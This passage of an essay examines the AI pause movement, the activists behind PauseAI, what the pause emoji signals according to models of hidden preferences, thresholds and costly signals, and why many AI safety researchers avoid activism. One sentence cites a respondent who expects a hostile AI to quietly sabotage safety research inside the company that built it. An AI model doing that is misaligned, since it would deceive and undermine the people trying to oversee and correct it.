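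When Elmore applied for funding in July 2023, she was living on a gift from one donor that covered two months' expenses, and she had no other funder for the period after that. She later lost much of a social circle that she compared to an extended family. Going public was therefore a poor way to win approval from the people around her. But a commenter on her farewell post pointed out that her writing about AI had received mostly favourable votes on the EA Forum over the previous two years, and that PauseAI had ranked very well in the forum's annual vote on where to donate, although it won no money. Elmore replied that her quarrel was with the core community in the Bay Area. She now runs an organisation with a staff of three and a projected annual budget of $440,000, but she could not have counted on any of that when she left her job.

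Other founders, such as Joep Meindertsma, risked less. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he spent several years reading about AI safety before deciding to give most of his time to preventing a catastrophe. The podcast's biography of him still lists him as chief executive of his software company, so he presumably had work to go back to.

When supporters make large sacrifices, that is good evidence that they aren't just showing off. It is weaker evidence that they aren't acting out of tribal loyalty, because people also make large sacrifices for their groups, and some groups expect it. A better test is how supporters treat outsiders. In early 2026 Miller was looking forward to marching with Pull the Plug, which campaigns mostly about AI's present harms, even though he had noticed that people in AI safety tend to like such coalitions in theory but have misgivings in practice. Someone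 who mainly wanted to mark out an in-group would probably not have organised that march.

Elmore's behaviour is harder to interpret. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an introduction to an interview with her for the website Foom, describes how she called Joe Carlsmith, a well-known researcher, a "sellout" after he explained at length why he was joining Anthropic despite thinking that companies like it might destroy humanity's future. The remark sounds like an attempt to police who belongs to the group, but it is also what anyone who sincerely believed that working at an AI company was wrong would say, and she had been making the same complaint about safety researchers since at least early 2024. The interviewer, who had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, found that her remark clarified his own view.

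Both activists have stayed involved since 2023. Elmore protested outside Meta's San Francisco building in September 2023, according to the forum user jacobjacob in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. By her count, 25 people came. In March 2026 she gave a speech at the Stop the AI Race march, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Miller was one of the two people at the London protest in 2023 and was still organising in 2026. A passing fashion would not explain three years of activism, but we know about Elmore and Miller because they stayed. Nobody has traced the people who came to a protest in 2023 and never returned, and there may be many more of them.

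The PauseCon participant's account has the best evidence of work that gets little recognition. One local organiser told the conference that he had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until the staff came round. Volunteers hauled hundreds of pounds of signs and equipment to the Capitol and back. PauseAI, the international group, also depends on people like this. In 2026 it disclosed that its money would last only until October. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* asked what PauseAI had told the organisers of local chapters, who give a lot of time and mostly manage without central help. The PauseCon stories should be treated with some caution because volunteers told them to fellow supporters, who do recognise persistence.

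Attending one protest is weaker evidence that someone supports a pause. One man who had attended a protest against Meta later said he would be OK with a pause if the chance of doom from AI were greater than about one in three. He had gone because he thought Meta was careless about safety, and he still wasn't sure he had made a good decision. Saying that you plan to attend is even weaker evidence. A reader told Miller that his essay had convinced them to join the next protest in New York. They said they had just missed one and promised to come in September, but there is no record of whether they did.

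There is almost no evidence about people who display the pause symbol and do nothing else. In *Holly Elmore on pausing AI, protesting, warning shots & more*, an episode of her podcast, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse gives her own and Elmore's X display names, and both contain the symbol. But both women do more than display it, and they are easy to find because Elmore runs a campaign and Hastings-Woodhouse a podcast, so they tell us little about an anonymous account with two bars after its name. Researchers could settle part of this cheaply by listing the accounts that carry the symbol on a given day, checking a year later how many had kept it, and asking their owners whether they had marched, donated or written to a legislator. They would need to ask the same of similar users without the symbol, since people who post about AI all day may do more of these things anyway.

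## How could a small visible sign change what other people do?

Someone who puts ⏸️ beside their name and does nothing else may still affect the people who see it. Those people might discover that others share a worry they had kept to themselves, or feel safe going public because enough of their friends already have. They might also take the sign as evidence that its owner is sincere. The main theories of these effects come from work on revolutions, riots and job applications, and are decades older than the campaign for an AI pause.

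### Support that people hide

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) asked why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise almost everybody beforehand. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, the exiled opposition leader, privately told his associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's explanation is that people who disliked the regime had been hiding their dislike. When the Shah founded a new party four years before the revolution, most politically significant Iranians hurried to join, and later accounts show that many resented doing so.

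Kuran distinguishes a person's private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, from the one they express in public. Someone deciding what to say in public weighs the rewards and punishments from others against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. They ignore their own effect on the outcome, because one voice makes almost no difference. Siding with the opposition becomes more rewarding as the opposition grows, so the decision depends on how many others the person expects to do the same. People who badly want change speak up while the opposition is still small, and milder supporters wait until it grows.

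The result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each believes that few others do. Visible signs could end it, but only under certain conditions. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly supports the opposition and nobody expects that to change. If some event convinces people that more than 20% support it, the most discontented come forward, which emboldens the next group, and eventually everyone joins. If they expect only 15%, fewer than 15% come forward, expectations fall, and open support shrinks back to nothing. In another example, where siding openly with the opposition is less rewarding, the tipping point is 50%. If too few people want change, even a dramatic revelation about public opinion can't start a movement.

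Kuran weights these percentages by influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Likewise, a pause symbol beside the name of a senior researcher at an AI company should affect expectations more than one on an anonymous account.

The theory fits a workplace or a research community better than a whole country. Kuran assumed that ordinary people can't easily learn what their fellow citizens think, because polls are expensive. But pollsters have asked the public about AI since 2023, and Holly Elmore took up campaigning after seeing such polls. A researcher still can't learn from national polls what the twenty people in her office think, and those are the people who could make her working life unpleasant. If three of them added ⏸️ to their names, she would learn that some of her colleagues support a pause.

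Rare signs can also lead people to underestimate support. Suppose 40 of 100 colleagues privately favour a pause but only three display the symbol. Anyone who treats the symbols as a count will estimate support at 3%, and may feel more alone than if the symbol did not exist.

Campaigners could easily abuse the idea of hidden support, because whenever few people back them openly, they can claim that the rest are afraid to speak. Kuran's own cases offer little protection against this. *Now out of Never* applies his theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. We know they hid it because the governments fell. Before an event like that, only something like a confidential survey could show whether a silent majority exists.

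### How one person can start or stop a chain

Even when everyone can see what everyone else is doing, the outcome can depend on a single person. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each member of a crowd a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

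He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might begin. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins. The chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

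The same calculation works for any mix of people. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd F(0) is 1%, because one person will act alone. F(1%) is also 1%, because nobody has a threshold of 1, so nothing more happens.

Granovetter found similar jumps in a less artificial crowd than one with thresholds from 0 to 99. He let the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When thresholds vary only a little, about six people end up joining. Once the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the total jumps to nearly 100, even though the average threshold is still 25.

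Friendships can also change who joins. Suppose someone will join once half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. If they are all strangers, this person stays out. But if 15 of the person's 20 friends in the crowd have joined, and each friend counts double, the person in effect sees 63 participants out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Social media probably strengthens this effect, because people choose most of the accounts they follow. The pause symbol can look common to someone whose friends use it, even if hardly anyone else does. Friendships can also stop participation from spreading. When Granovetter's colleague simulated the 0-to-99 crowd with friendships added, the most common result for most settings was a single rioter.

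A person's threshold for joining in depends on the act and the situation. Someone might add an emoji after seeing five friends do so, yet refuse to march until thousands are in the street. Because the decision to march depends on the number of marchers, the emoji could spread through a whole network without bringing one extra person to a protest.

People who act at the same time aren't necessarily influencing one another. Granovetter uses Max Weber's example of people in a street who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Few of them are copying their neighbours. When tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September 2026, many may have been reacting to the same news. If many people started displaying pause symbols in such a week, it would be just as hard to tell whether they were influencing one another or reacting to the news.

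The evidence for the model in Granovetter's paper is modest. A doctoral student, David Dozier, tested it on records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. He used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics predicted her threshold, then forecast adoption in the other five. The model forecast adoption much better than standard methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Researchers could not have measured some of the characteristics before the women decided, so the good forecasts overstate how well the model could predict adoption in advance. Nobody has run a similar test for ⏸️, so we don't know whether its users have the thresholds that a chain would need.

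### What can a free sign prove?

Anyone can type an emoji, so an observer has reason to wonder whether the person who typed it cares. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal can resolve that kind of doubt. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

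Less productive workers will skip education if 1 > 2 − y*, so the education requirement y* must be above 1. More productive workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody better at the job. Both groups would meet a requirement below 1, and neither would choose to meet one above 2.

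The same reasoning applies to political signs. If displaying a sign brings a benefit B, it separates sincere people from indifferent ones only when

cost to the sincere < B < cost to the indifferent.

These costs can be psychological as well as financial, as Spence explicitly says. *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* (Gintis, Smith and Bowles, 2001) shows that signalling can stay honest even when it costs sincere people nothing, as long as it costs pretenders enough. Typing ⏸️ is equally easy for everyone, so if the symbol is evidence of sincerity, that is because displaying it is socially or psychologically harder for people who don't mean it.

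In an example with invented numbers, 20 people in a community of 100 sincerely want an AI pause and 80 are indifferent. Displaying the symbol earns approval worth 5. It also attracts some ridicule, which hurts everyone who displays it equally. Indifferent people who display it lose 3 more than sincere ones, because they have to defend an opinion they don't hold.

| Ridicule | Cost to the sincere | Cost to the indifferent | Who displays the symbol | Sincere people among those who do |
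|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 9 | nobody | none to count |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | the 20 sincere people | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | all 100 | 20 of 100 |

When ridicule is at 4, a stranger who sees the symbol can be confident that its owner is sincere. Once the symbol becomes fashionable and ridicule falls to 1, insincere people also benefit from displaying it. Everyone then displays it, so its owner has a 20% chance of being sincere, the same as a person picked at random, and the stranger learns nothing from it. When ridicule rises to 6, even sincere people remove the symbol, and the community ends up in the kind of silence that Kuran described.

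Approval would probably fall below 5. If people admired the symbol as a mark of commitment, they would admire it less once they noticed that most of its users don't care. If approval dropped to 3 while ridicule stayed at 1, only sincere people would keep using the symbol. Employers in Spence's model similarly revise their beliefs as they see how the people they hired perform. Social media users learn more slowly because they rarely find out whether a stranger using the symbol is sincere.

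Gintis and colleagues give another reason why numbers matter. In their model, people signal a hidden quality to attract allies, and each observer picks one ally at random from those who signal. If a share p of the group has the quality and only they signal, each can expect a reward of s/p, where s is the value of being chosen by one observer. Signalling stays honest only if this reward is greater than the cost of signalling for people who have the quality and less than the cost for pretenders. If s is 1 and the two costs are 2 and 5 (again, invented numbers), the signal works only while between 20% and 50% of the group has the quality. Below that range, the reward is large enough to tempt pretenders. Above it, so many people compete to be chosen that signalling isn't worthwhile even for those who have the quality.

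It is therefore hard for a campaign to make its sign common and keep it informative. Kuran's and Granovetter's mechanisms depend on many visible supporters, which favours an easy sign with little stigma, but each sign is then weaker evidence about the person displaying it. People who promote ⏸️ have little reason to worry about this yet. The symbol is far from fashionable outside a few online circles, and a campaign that draws hundreds to its marches probably has more to gain from being noticed than it would lose through a few insincere followers.

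### What studies of similar signs found

In *Slava Ukraini*, Hare and Jones (2023) use "identity activism" to mean displaying a movement's symbol in a space meant for describing oneself. They studied the Ukrainian flag emoji, which Twitter users added to their names and bios to show support after the Russian invasion of 2022. Displaying the pause symbol in this way is also identity activism, although far fewer people have heard of the proposal it stands for.

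Profile emoji carry some information about their owners. *Emoji and Self-Identity in Twitter Bios* (Li, Longinos and colleagues, 2020) compared the emoji in users' self-descriptions with the content of their tweets. People with different emoji in their bios tended to write about different topics, and the average sentiment of their tweets differed. Users and their followers also chose similar types of emoji. This could be because people copy the accounts they follow or because they follow others like themselves. In either case, much of the audience for a pause symbol probably leans towards a pause already. The symbol may help those people find one another, but it is a poor way to reach anyone else.

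Experiments on token support, meaning small, easy gestures such as wearing a ribbon or joining a Facebook group, raise the concern that people who show support publicly may then do less to help. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) reports experiments in which participants could support a cause publicly or privately and were then asked for something more demanding, such as money or time. In one experiment on a university campus, some people received a remembrance poppy to wear and others received one in an envelope, before being asked to donate. Those who had shown their support privately gave more. The researchers' explanation is that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of their own values. The effect also depended on how connected people felt to the cause, so it is risky to apply the result to committed supporters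 of an AI pause, who have often thought about the subject for years.

Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014), in *The Structure of Online Activism*, studied behaviour outside the laboratory using complete donation and recruitment records for 1.2 million members of the Save Darfur "Cause" on Facebook. The Cause campaigned against mass killing in western Sudan. More than 99% of members gave no money through it, and roughly seven in ten recruited nobody. The researchers concluded that Facebook had created an illusion of activism. The records show that a huge membership can contain very little further activity, but not that joining made people less active. Most members might have done nothing for Darfur anyway, and some may have donated by other routes.

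Both studies mainly measure what supporters do after making a small gesture. The mechanisms above depend more on how the gesture affects the people who see it, which is a harder question to answer. No published study appears to have measured the pause symbol's effect on either group. Researchers could recruit a few hundred supporters willing to adopt the symbol and randomly assign each to add it now or wait six months. They could then compare how many of each group's followers thought their friends supported a pause, and how many had said they supported one themselves.

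### The orange diamond

The closest parallel to the pause symbol comes from effective altruism. The organisation Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their lifetime income to effective charities. In July 2024 it suggested that those who had taken the pledge add a small orange diamond (🔸), like the one beside Elmore's name, to their usernames.

Jeff Kaufman, who sits on the board of the organisation's American branch, held back for a while before adding the diamond to his username, even on the EA Forum. He has taken the pledge, publishes his donations and believes that a norm of generous giving is hard to build if people keep their giving private. He compared the diamond to a wedding ring, since both show that someone has made a serious commitment. But he thought that any emoji in a username made its owner look like "a very online person", and that bringing his advocacy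 into unrelated conversations was intrusive. He also supports more housing, more immigration and more independence for children, and did not want a row of symbols after his name. He eventually added the diamond only on the EA Forum, where he best understood how readers would take it.

His objections apply at least as strongly to ⏸️. A display name also appears when a person is talking about football or a family illness, and readers who dislike the politics of AI can't read those posts without seeing the symbol. But Kaufman's compromise has a drawback too, because a sign that appears only where most readers know the cause will seldom tell anyone something new.

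Other effective altruists accused users of the diamond of virtue signalling, or displaying moral views to win approval. One critic argued that most readers of the EA Forum already knew about the pledge, so the diamond would mainly put pressure on people who had not taken it, some of whom had good reasons not to. A defender agreed that the diamond created pressure but said that norms worked this way. He considered a username icon a mild form of pressure and saw nothing insincere in signalling support for a norm that one actually followed. Another participant liked the idea of everyone knowing people who had pledged, but worried that if 90% of users displayed the diamond, the remaining 10% would feel conspicuous.

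The defender's reply works better for the diamond than for ⏸️. The diamond means that its owner has pledged a large sum, so the pledge supplies the cost that the emoji itself lacks. Anyone who displays it without having pledged is lying. This meaning seems to restrain even people who are entitled to use it. One pledger who was not currently giving 10%, for example, felt unable to promote the pledge. The pause symbol expresses an opinion about policy. Its owner need not have done or promised anything, so observers have much less evidence to judge by.

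⏸️ is easier to spread than the diamond because it requires no commitment, so anyone who agrees can adopt it the same day. But while people moved by the diamond can do what it stands for by pledging their own money, people moved by ⏸️ can't pause AI. They can copy the symbol, which may influence the next person, or look for something else to do.

Someone who takes the giving pledge because of social pressure may still send money to a charity, while someone who adds ⏸️ for the same reason contributes only the appearance of agreement. Kuran warned that a victorious revolution gains supporters who privately preferred the old order but now find it safer to cheer for the new one. If the pause symbol became the norm in a company or online community, the people hiding their opinions there would be the ones who opposed a pause.

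## Why do many AI safety researchers keep their distance?

In 2025 a computer science student posted on LessWrong, where many readers think advanced AI could kill everyone. The student argued that either everyone in AI safety who wants to slow AI down should publicly support PauseAI, or, if pausing AI is much more popular than PauseAI, somebody should do something about that gap. The student had noticed that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute both favoured a pause but didn't tell people to support PauseAI.

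One reader who answered supports PauseAI US and has defended it in public, but feels silly every time. This reader wrote that machine learning research and long policy reports feel high status, whereas "public protests feel low status", and that people would rather not be seen asking for something low-status. The reader suspected that many others felt the same way. People rarely invent embarrassing feelings about a cause they support, so this reader probably does feel this way, but the account is weak evidence about everyone else. Most of the others who answered offered arguments, several of which don't depend on whether protesting is low status.

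### Is it worth asking for something unlikely?

Some respondents thought a pause was out of reach. One pointed out that the Trump administration would have to organise a treaty against the technology that gives the US its only clear economic lead. Another thought that earlier appeals for caution, including the 2023 letter, had come to look like false alarms. Respondents who took this view worried about using up political capital, the limited goodwill that officials show a community before they stop listening. They wanted to influence regulation straight away. Some preferred to ask for reporting and transparency rules, which are hard to argue against, while others preferred to persuade companies to control their own models better.

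A reader who disagreed thought that supporting a pause would do researchers little harm, at least if they admitted that it isn't politically possible yet. This reader thought the researchers who dismissed a pause even in theory did the real damage, because they narrowed the Overton window for weaker proposals too. A defender of the cautious approach answered that opponents would ignore the admission and accuse anyone who asked for a pause, even while offering to negotiate, of wanting to destroy America's advantage over its rivals or bomb data centres. The defender recalled how much opponents had lied about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that failed in 2024. But that example also counts against keeping quiet, because SB 1047 fell far short of a pause and, by the defender's account, its opponents misrepresented it anyway.

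Will Petillo, who organises with PauseAI, responded to the charge that activism is self-defeating. On 1 April 2025 he joked on LessWrong that PauseAI and the accelerationists should switch sides. Three days later he published a serious sequel, because he thought the joke contained enough truth to need an answer. He asked readers to imagine a pause that lasts only five minutes but is truly enforced in every country. The pause itself would make no difference to AI, but governments would first have to agree on terms and find a way to hold one another to them, and a world that had done so could make much better decisions. He also argued that trying for a pause is the best way to find out what stands in its way. This is a good answer to people who think a short pause is pointless, but a weaker one to those who expect that trying for a pause now would make others less willing to listen to them.

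### Asking too early

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose opinions others in the field often cite, has said he didn't sign the 2023 letter because he thought a pause would be "much more impactful later on", and that an early one, especially a voluntary one, might use up the chance to pause when it mattered more. He said he might think differently about a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers. Even if an early pause did some good, he would put it far down his list of requests to policymakers, because its political downsides were large relative to the benefit. He would rather ask for intense work on alignment and for governments to be able to supervise the companies.

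In 2024, a commenter on the EA Forum cited Shulman as someone who thought a pause would increase the risk. Holly Elmore replied that people were misreading him, and said he had recently messaged her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses. His published words partly support both the commenter and Elmore. He was open to an international agreement, which is what PauseAI asks for, but he also objected to the timing, and that objection applies however many countries take part.

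The commenter added that society might get only one chance at a pause, and should save it for when AI is speeding up its own development tenfold. Elmore called this asinine. She argued that people warm to a pause as they become familiar with the idea, that nobody can reliably time a political demand, and that anyone who wants a pause at any date has to start asking now.

Shulman and Elmore were partly addressing different questions, since Shulman worried about pausing too early and Elmore defended asking for a pause. A country that paused for six months and saw no benefit might well refuse to pause again, but an unsuccessful request seems less harmful. The 2023 letter failed, and two and a half years later a more demanding statement about superintelligence attracted more signatures. The comparison isn't exact, because the statement had a narrower target, but it gives little support to the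 idea that campaigners who ask and fail have wasted their only chance.

Other objections about timing concern the technology. One respondent to the student thought humanity would be much safer if it never built superintelligence, but wasn't sure companies should stop at once, because they didn't think the models then in development posed an existential threat. Many technical researchers also believe they need stronger models to study before a pause would be useful. Another respondent argued that PauseAI's strategy relies on a warning shot, a visible accident that frightens people into acting, but that a hostile AI would more likely sabotage safety research quietly inside the company that built it. Petillo's sequel argues that society's reaction to a warning depends on the ideas and policies campaigners have prepared beforehand. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the possibility that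 no warning comes.

### Who would stop, and who wouldn't?

Many people in AI safety think that a pause by one careful company, or by the US alone, would let somebody more reckless take the lead. One respondent gave this as a reason for staying away from PauseAI, which they believed was asking responsible companies to stop unilaterally. PauseAI denies this. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the group's June 2026 funding appeal by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, lists "West pauses, China wins" among the ways the campaign could fail, and says the group demands a binding treaty, never a unilateral pause. The misunderstanding is easy to explain, since PauseAI protests outside particular companies. Elmore has also said that, although PauseAI doesn't advocate unilateral pauses, she still somewhat disagrees that they would be bad.

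Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to a negotiated pause, satirized this confusion in a dialogue. A pause supporter explains that he wants both the US and China to stop, and even offers better objections to his own position, such as that China might refuse to sign or might sign and cheat. His opponent only repeats that the supporter wants America to stop alone. Some readers complained that the opponent was a straw man. Another said the dialogue was close to a transcript of discussions with the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks.

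The same readers had a more useful criticism about what happens if the US asks China for a joint pause and China refuses. The US must then either stop anyway or carry on. One reader suspected that many supporters would secretly prefer to stop anyway, because people who believe superintelligence will kill everybody, whoever builds it, have little reason to care who builds it first. Another thought that China would use even a joint pause to catch up in making chips, unless the agreement also covered chip factories. Somebody replied that if China is behind, it has more reason to sign now than it will have in a few years.

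One LessWrong respondent spent less than an hour building a model in which racing raises the chance that the US wins from 70% to 75% but cuts the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 25%. If a good outcome requires both, and the two are independent, racing lowers the chance of a good outcome from 35% (0.70 × 0.50) to about 19% (0.75 × 0.25). The modeller concluded that racing destroys roughly half the expected value of the future. A critic pointed out that this compares a fast race with a slower one. A country that stopped indefinitely on its own would surely have less than a 70% chance of winning. On the same figures, stopping would still beat racing if that chance stayed above 37.5%, but after a long enough pause it would presumably fall well below that. The numbers are guesses and can't settle the question, but the model shows how someone can oppose both racing and stopping alone.

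Enforcement was a central issue in 2023, when the EA Forum held a debate about an AI pause and Alexander wrote an essay on the different positions. A critic commenting on the essay argued that a permanent pause can't allow any exceptions, since a system built in Singapore or Switzerland would defeat a ban in America. Controls on nuclear weapons had not stopped North Korea from getting them, the critic said, and AI is more useful than a bomb and easier to research in secret. Governments would therefore have to tighten their restrictions decade after decade, until they had something like a global police state. Alexander thought a less dramatic outcome was more likely. He wrote that governments often stop things almost by accident, by making them annoying to do, and he could imagine regulation delaying AI for decades in that way.

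A defender of the pause replied that North Korea had got its weapons decades later than it otherwise would have, and that a similar delay would give researchers a long time to work on alignment. The defender added that inspections might not have to continue forever, because countries might stop wanting very capable systems if people learned during the pause that such systems were always dangerous. The critic had never denied that a pause could last a decade or two without extreme measures, so the two mainly disagreed about whether anybody was really proposing a longer one. Elmore's "indefinite" pause, which ends only when somebody solves the safety problem, could last longer than two decades.

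A pause might also push AI research out of sight. One of the student's respondents expected that governments could stop only private companies, and that military laboratories would take over the frontier within about three years, where no treaty could reach them. Another said they would be "overjoyed" to see AI research go underground, because secret teams couldn't build on one another's discoveries and the whole field would slow down. The two agreed that driving AI research underground would be very hard, but the first hoped to see safety work done in the open, while the second thought such work was achieving little.

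### Reputation by association

A December 2024 post on LessWrong was titled "Don't Associate AI Safety With Activism". Around the same time, somebody asked the EA Forum for criticisms of PauseAI, and several answers expressed a similar fear. One respondent called the group's protests juvenile and said that protesters called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. After another reader checked, the respondent conceded that the protesters in the video he had cited had called Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis "reckless" and chanted that various companies sucked. A third person thought this rather tame for a protest.

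A different respondent complained about a press release that made PauseAI sound unhinged, but the release came from Stop AI. In another thread, someone blamed PauseAI for interrupting a talk to call the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism a murderer, then withdrew the complaint because Stop AI had done it. These mistakes were unfair to PauseAI, but they support the worry that a researcher who endorses one group may have to answer for another. If people who follow the subject closely confuse the groups, a politician's assistant probably will too.

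An anonymous user with experience of lobbying in Washington argued that amateurs make AI policy work harder for professionals. The user compared it to a professional football team that trains together and scores some goals, but then has to spend its energy covering for an amateur who joins. A PauseAI supporter replied that nobody on the professional team was even trying to score. The lobbyist said this was false but could not say more, and the supporter answered that the secrecy was part of the problem. Outsiders can't judge who was right, because nobody described what the professionals had achieved.

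Volunteers' accounts offer some evidence that amateurs can be useful. One director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, wrote under the 2026 appeal that contacting politicians directly had worked better than he expected. He said fifty well-connected people would have more influence than he does, but in Australia those people weren't contacting politicians. His colleague struggled at first, spending about six hours on her first email and leaving her first meeting confused and demoralised. The chapter now sends experienced volunteers along with newcomers, which suggests it takes the complaint about amateurs seriously.

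Another critic accused PauseAI of copying climate activists without the scientific consensus that made them effective, and compared protesting about AI to holding an Extinction Rebellion demonstration in the middle of the nineteenth century. A supporter thought a fairer comparison was the late 1980s, when scientists were beginning to warn politicians about warming. The writer Erik Hoel had used the same history to argue for activism. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he wrote in 2023 that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, even though nobody had a foolproof plan. His argument depends on hindsight. We know that the climate scientists were right, but many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at around one in ten or less. Experiments have tested the separate question of whether protest puts off the wider public.

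### Simple demands and binding signatures

Researchers often dislike the wording they would be endorsing as well as the people they would be associated with. One of the student's respondents listed proposals on PauseAI's website that even many pessimists would find excessive. These included requiring approval for training runs as small as a billion parameters, which the respondent could have carried out alone, and banning the publication of algorithms that improve AI's performance. The respondent also thought the site's page on risks collected every bad thing anyone had ever said about AI. The student replied that the page was meant to lead the public gradually from familiar harms to stranger ones, and that the proposals were probably out of date, but neither point would reassure someone about to endorse the website.

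On the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett objected to the pause itself. He expects AI to bring better health and faster growth, so he thinks lives would be lost with every year of delay. He would oppose a five-year delay that reduced the risk of human extinction by 0.001 percentage points, but if it reduced the risk by 10 points, he would find the case for PauseAI much stronger and might even campaign for it. Two people replied that they expected a reduction of about 10 points or more. They and Barnett could accept the same moral trade-off and still disagree about a protest, because their estimates of how much a delay would reduce the risk differ by a factor of ten thousand.

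Campaigners see little use in such estimates. One supporter said that any other industry that carried even a 1% risk of killing everyone would have to stop, so nobody needs a precise figure. A critic replied that safety rules in other industries rely on accident statistics, while the 1% is a guess. Blunt demands also have a practical advantage, because hedged demands, like the promise to pause if every other company does, "can only rally so many people", as Transformer argued in 2026.

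Some researchers treat a signature as a factual statement of what they believe. One LessWrong reader agreed with much of the 2023 letter but would not sign it. The letter asked companies to spend the pause developing rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and he did not believe any such rules existed. If he signed and the companies came back after six months with something they called safe, he would have to object. They could then fairly ask why he had signed a letter saying it was possible, and they would have no reason to trust him again.

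Somebody pointed out that the letter said "at least" six months, so a signatory could mean much longer. The reader accepted the correction, thought about it overnight and still refused to sign. He also objected to the call for governments to step in, because he trusted the judgement of technology executives more than that of most politicians and expected officials to use vague new powers badly. Another commenter said that people can support a policy without endorsing a poor argument for it, and that insisting on better arguments is a way of helping. The MIT students' interviews show that many signatories only partly believed the text they signed. Someone who signs only what they fully agree with will therefore be missing from the list, even if they want a pause more than many signatories do.

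### The activists' explanation

Elmore thinks most of these objections are excuses. In her account, people in AI safety trained for technical work, which has the highest status in their circle, and many work at AI companies, hope to, or have friends there. She says they therefore prefer to seek influence through access to companies and officials, and find reasons to reject anything that would spoil that access. She also says effective altruists wouldn't come to her protests, then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea.

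Some people with inside experience agree with part of this. A former OpenAI employee told Elmore that he had struggled with courage, especially while working there. He said the companies had made it cool to race ahead and uncool to say that doing so might kill everyone, and he thought money and peer pressure strongly affected even people who believed they were immune. A technical researcher said that the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause. These first-hand reports deserve some weight, although both came from people already sympathetic to her.

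The theory doesn't fit everyone. One critic told Elmore that he had never received money from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had no particular plan to work for an AI company, and just wasn't convinced by her. Another thought people could reasonably disagree, without hidden motives, about how the public will react to a pause movement and how much safety work is possible inside AI companies. Even where Elmore is right about someone's motives, that doesn't refute their arguments.

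### Elmore's quarrel with effective altruism

An error in a press release made a general disagreement personal. In February 2024 PauseAI US protested at OpenAI, partly over a change to the company's rules on military use. Elmore had written in the press release that OpenAI had broken its charter, its founding statement of principles, when it had only changed its usage policy. She says she was horrified when she noticed, spent hours tracking down and correcting the mistake, and told the protesters' group chat at once. Mikhail Samin, one of the protesters, thought this wasn't enough. By her account, he drafted a document that suggested she had deceived people and called for the effective altruism community to have some way to restrain unilateral action by prominent members.

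Elmore replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and would not submit to the community's rules. She wrote that effective altruism had a "serious courage problem", and described people who cared more about belonging to a technological elite than about what happened to the world. One commenter agreed that many people in AI governance lacked courage but doubted that shouting at them would help. By the end of 2025 Elmore had stopped calling herself an effective altruist, and told the forum that she no longer thought persuading its members was worth her time.

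Several people who replied to that farewell already agreed with much of what she wanted. One complained that she kept writing "you are wrong" to the whole forum, including people who were undecided about a pause or agreed with her. When another questioned whether antagonism wins support, she accused him of threatening not to care about a danger to the world because she had made him uncomfortable. A third commenter then explained that the man she had accused had worked with a member of her own team on the case for lobbying Congress, and that he would have recommended she hire him. A few readers praised her bluntness. Nobody has counted how many people she has won over or driven away.

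Elmore's dispute with funders began earlier. She says that in 2023 Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work, gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause as a policy. She now believes it was lying to her to protect Anthropic's interests, but the farewell post contains no evidence for that. One commenter noted that a funder may turn down an applicant because it strongly opposes the work or because the proposal fell just short of its standard. Elmore names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large supporter of AI safety work, as funders that did give money. She thinks this mix of donors leaves PauseAI US more independent than most charities that effective altruists support.

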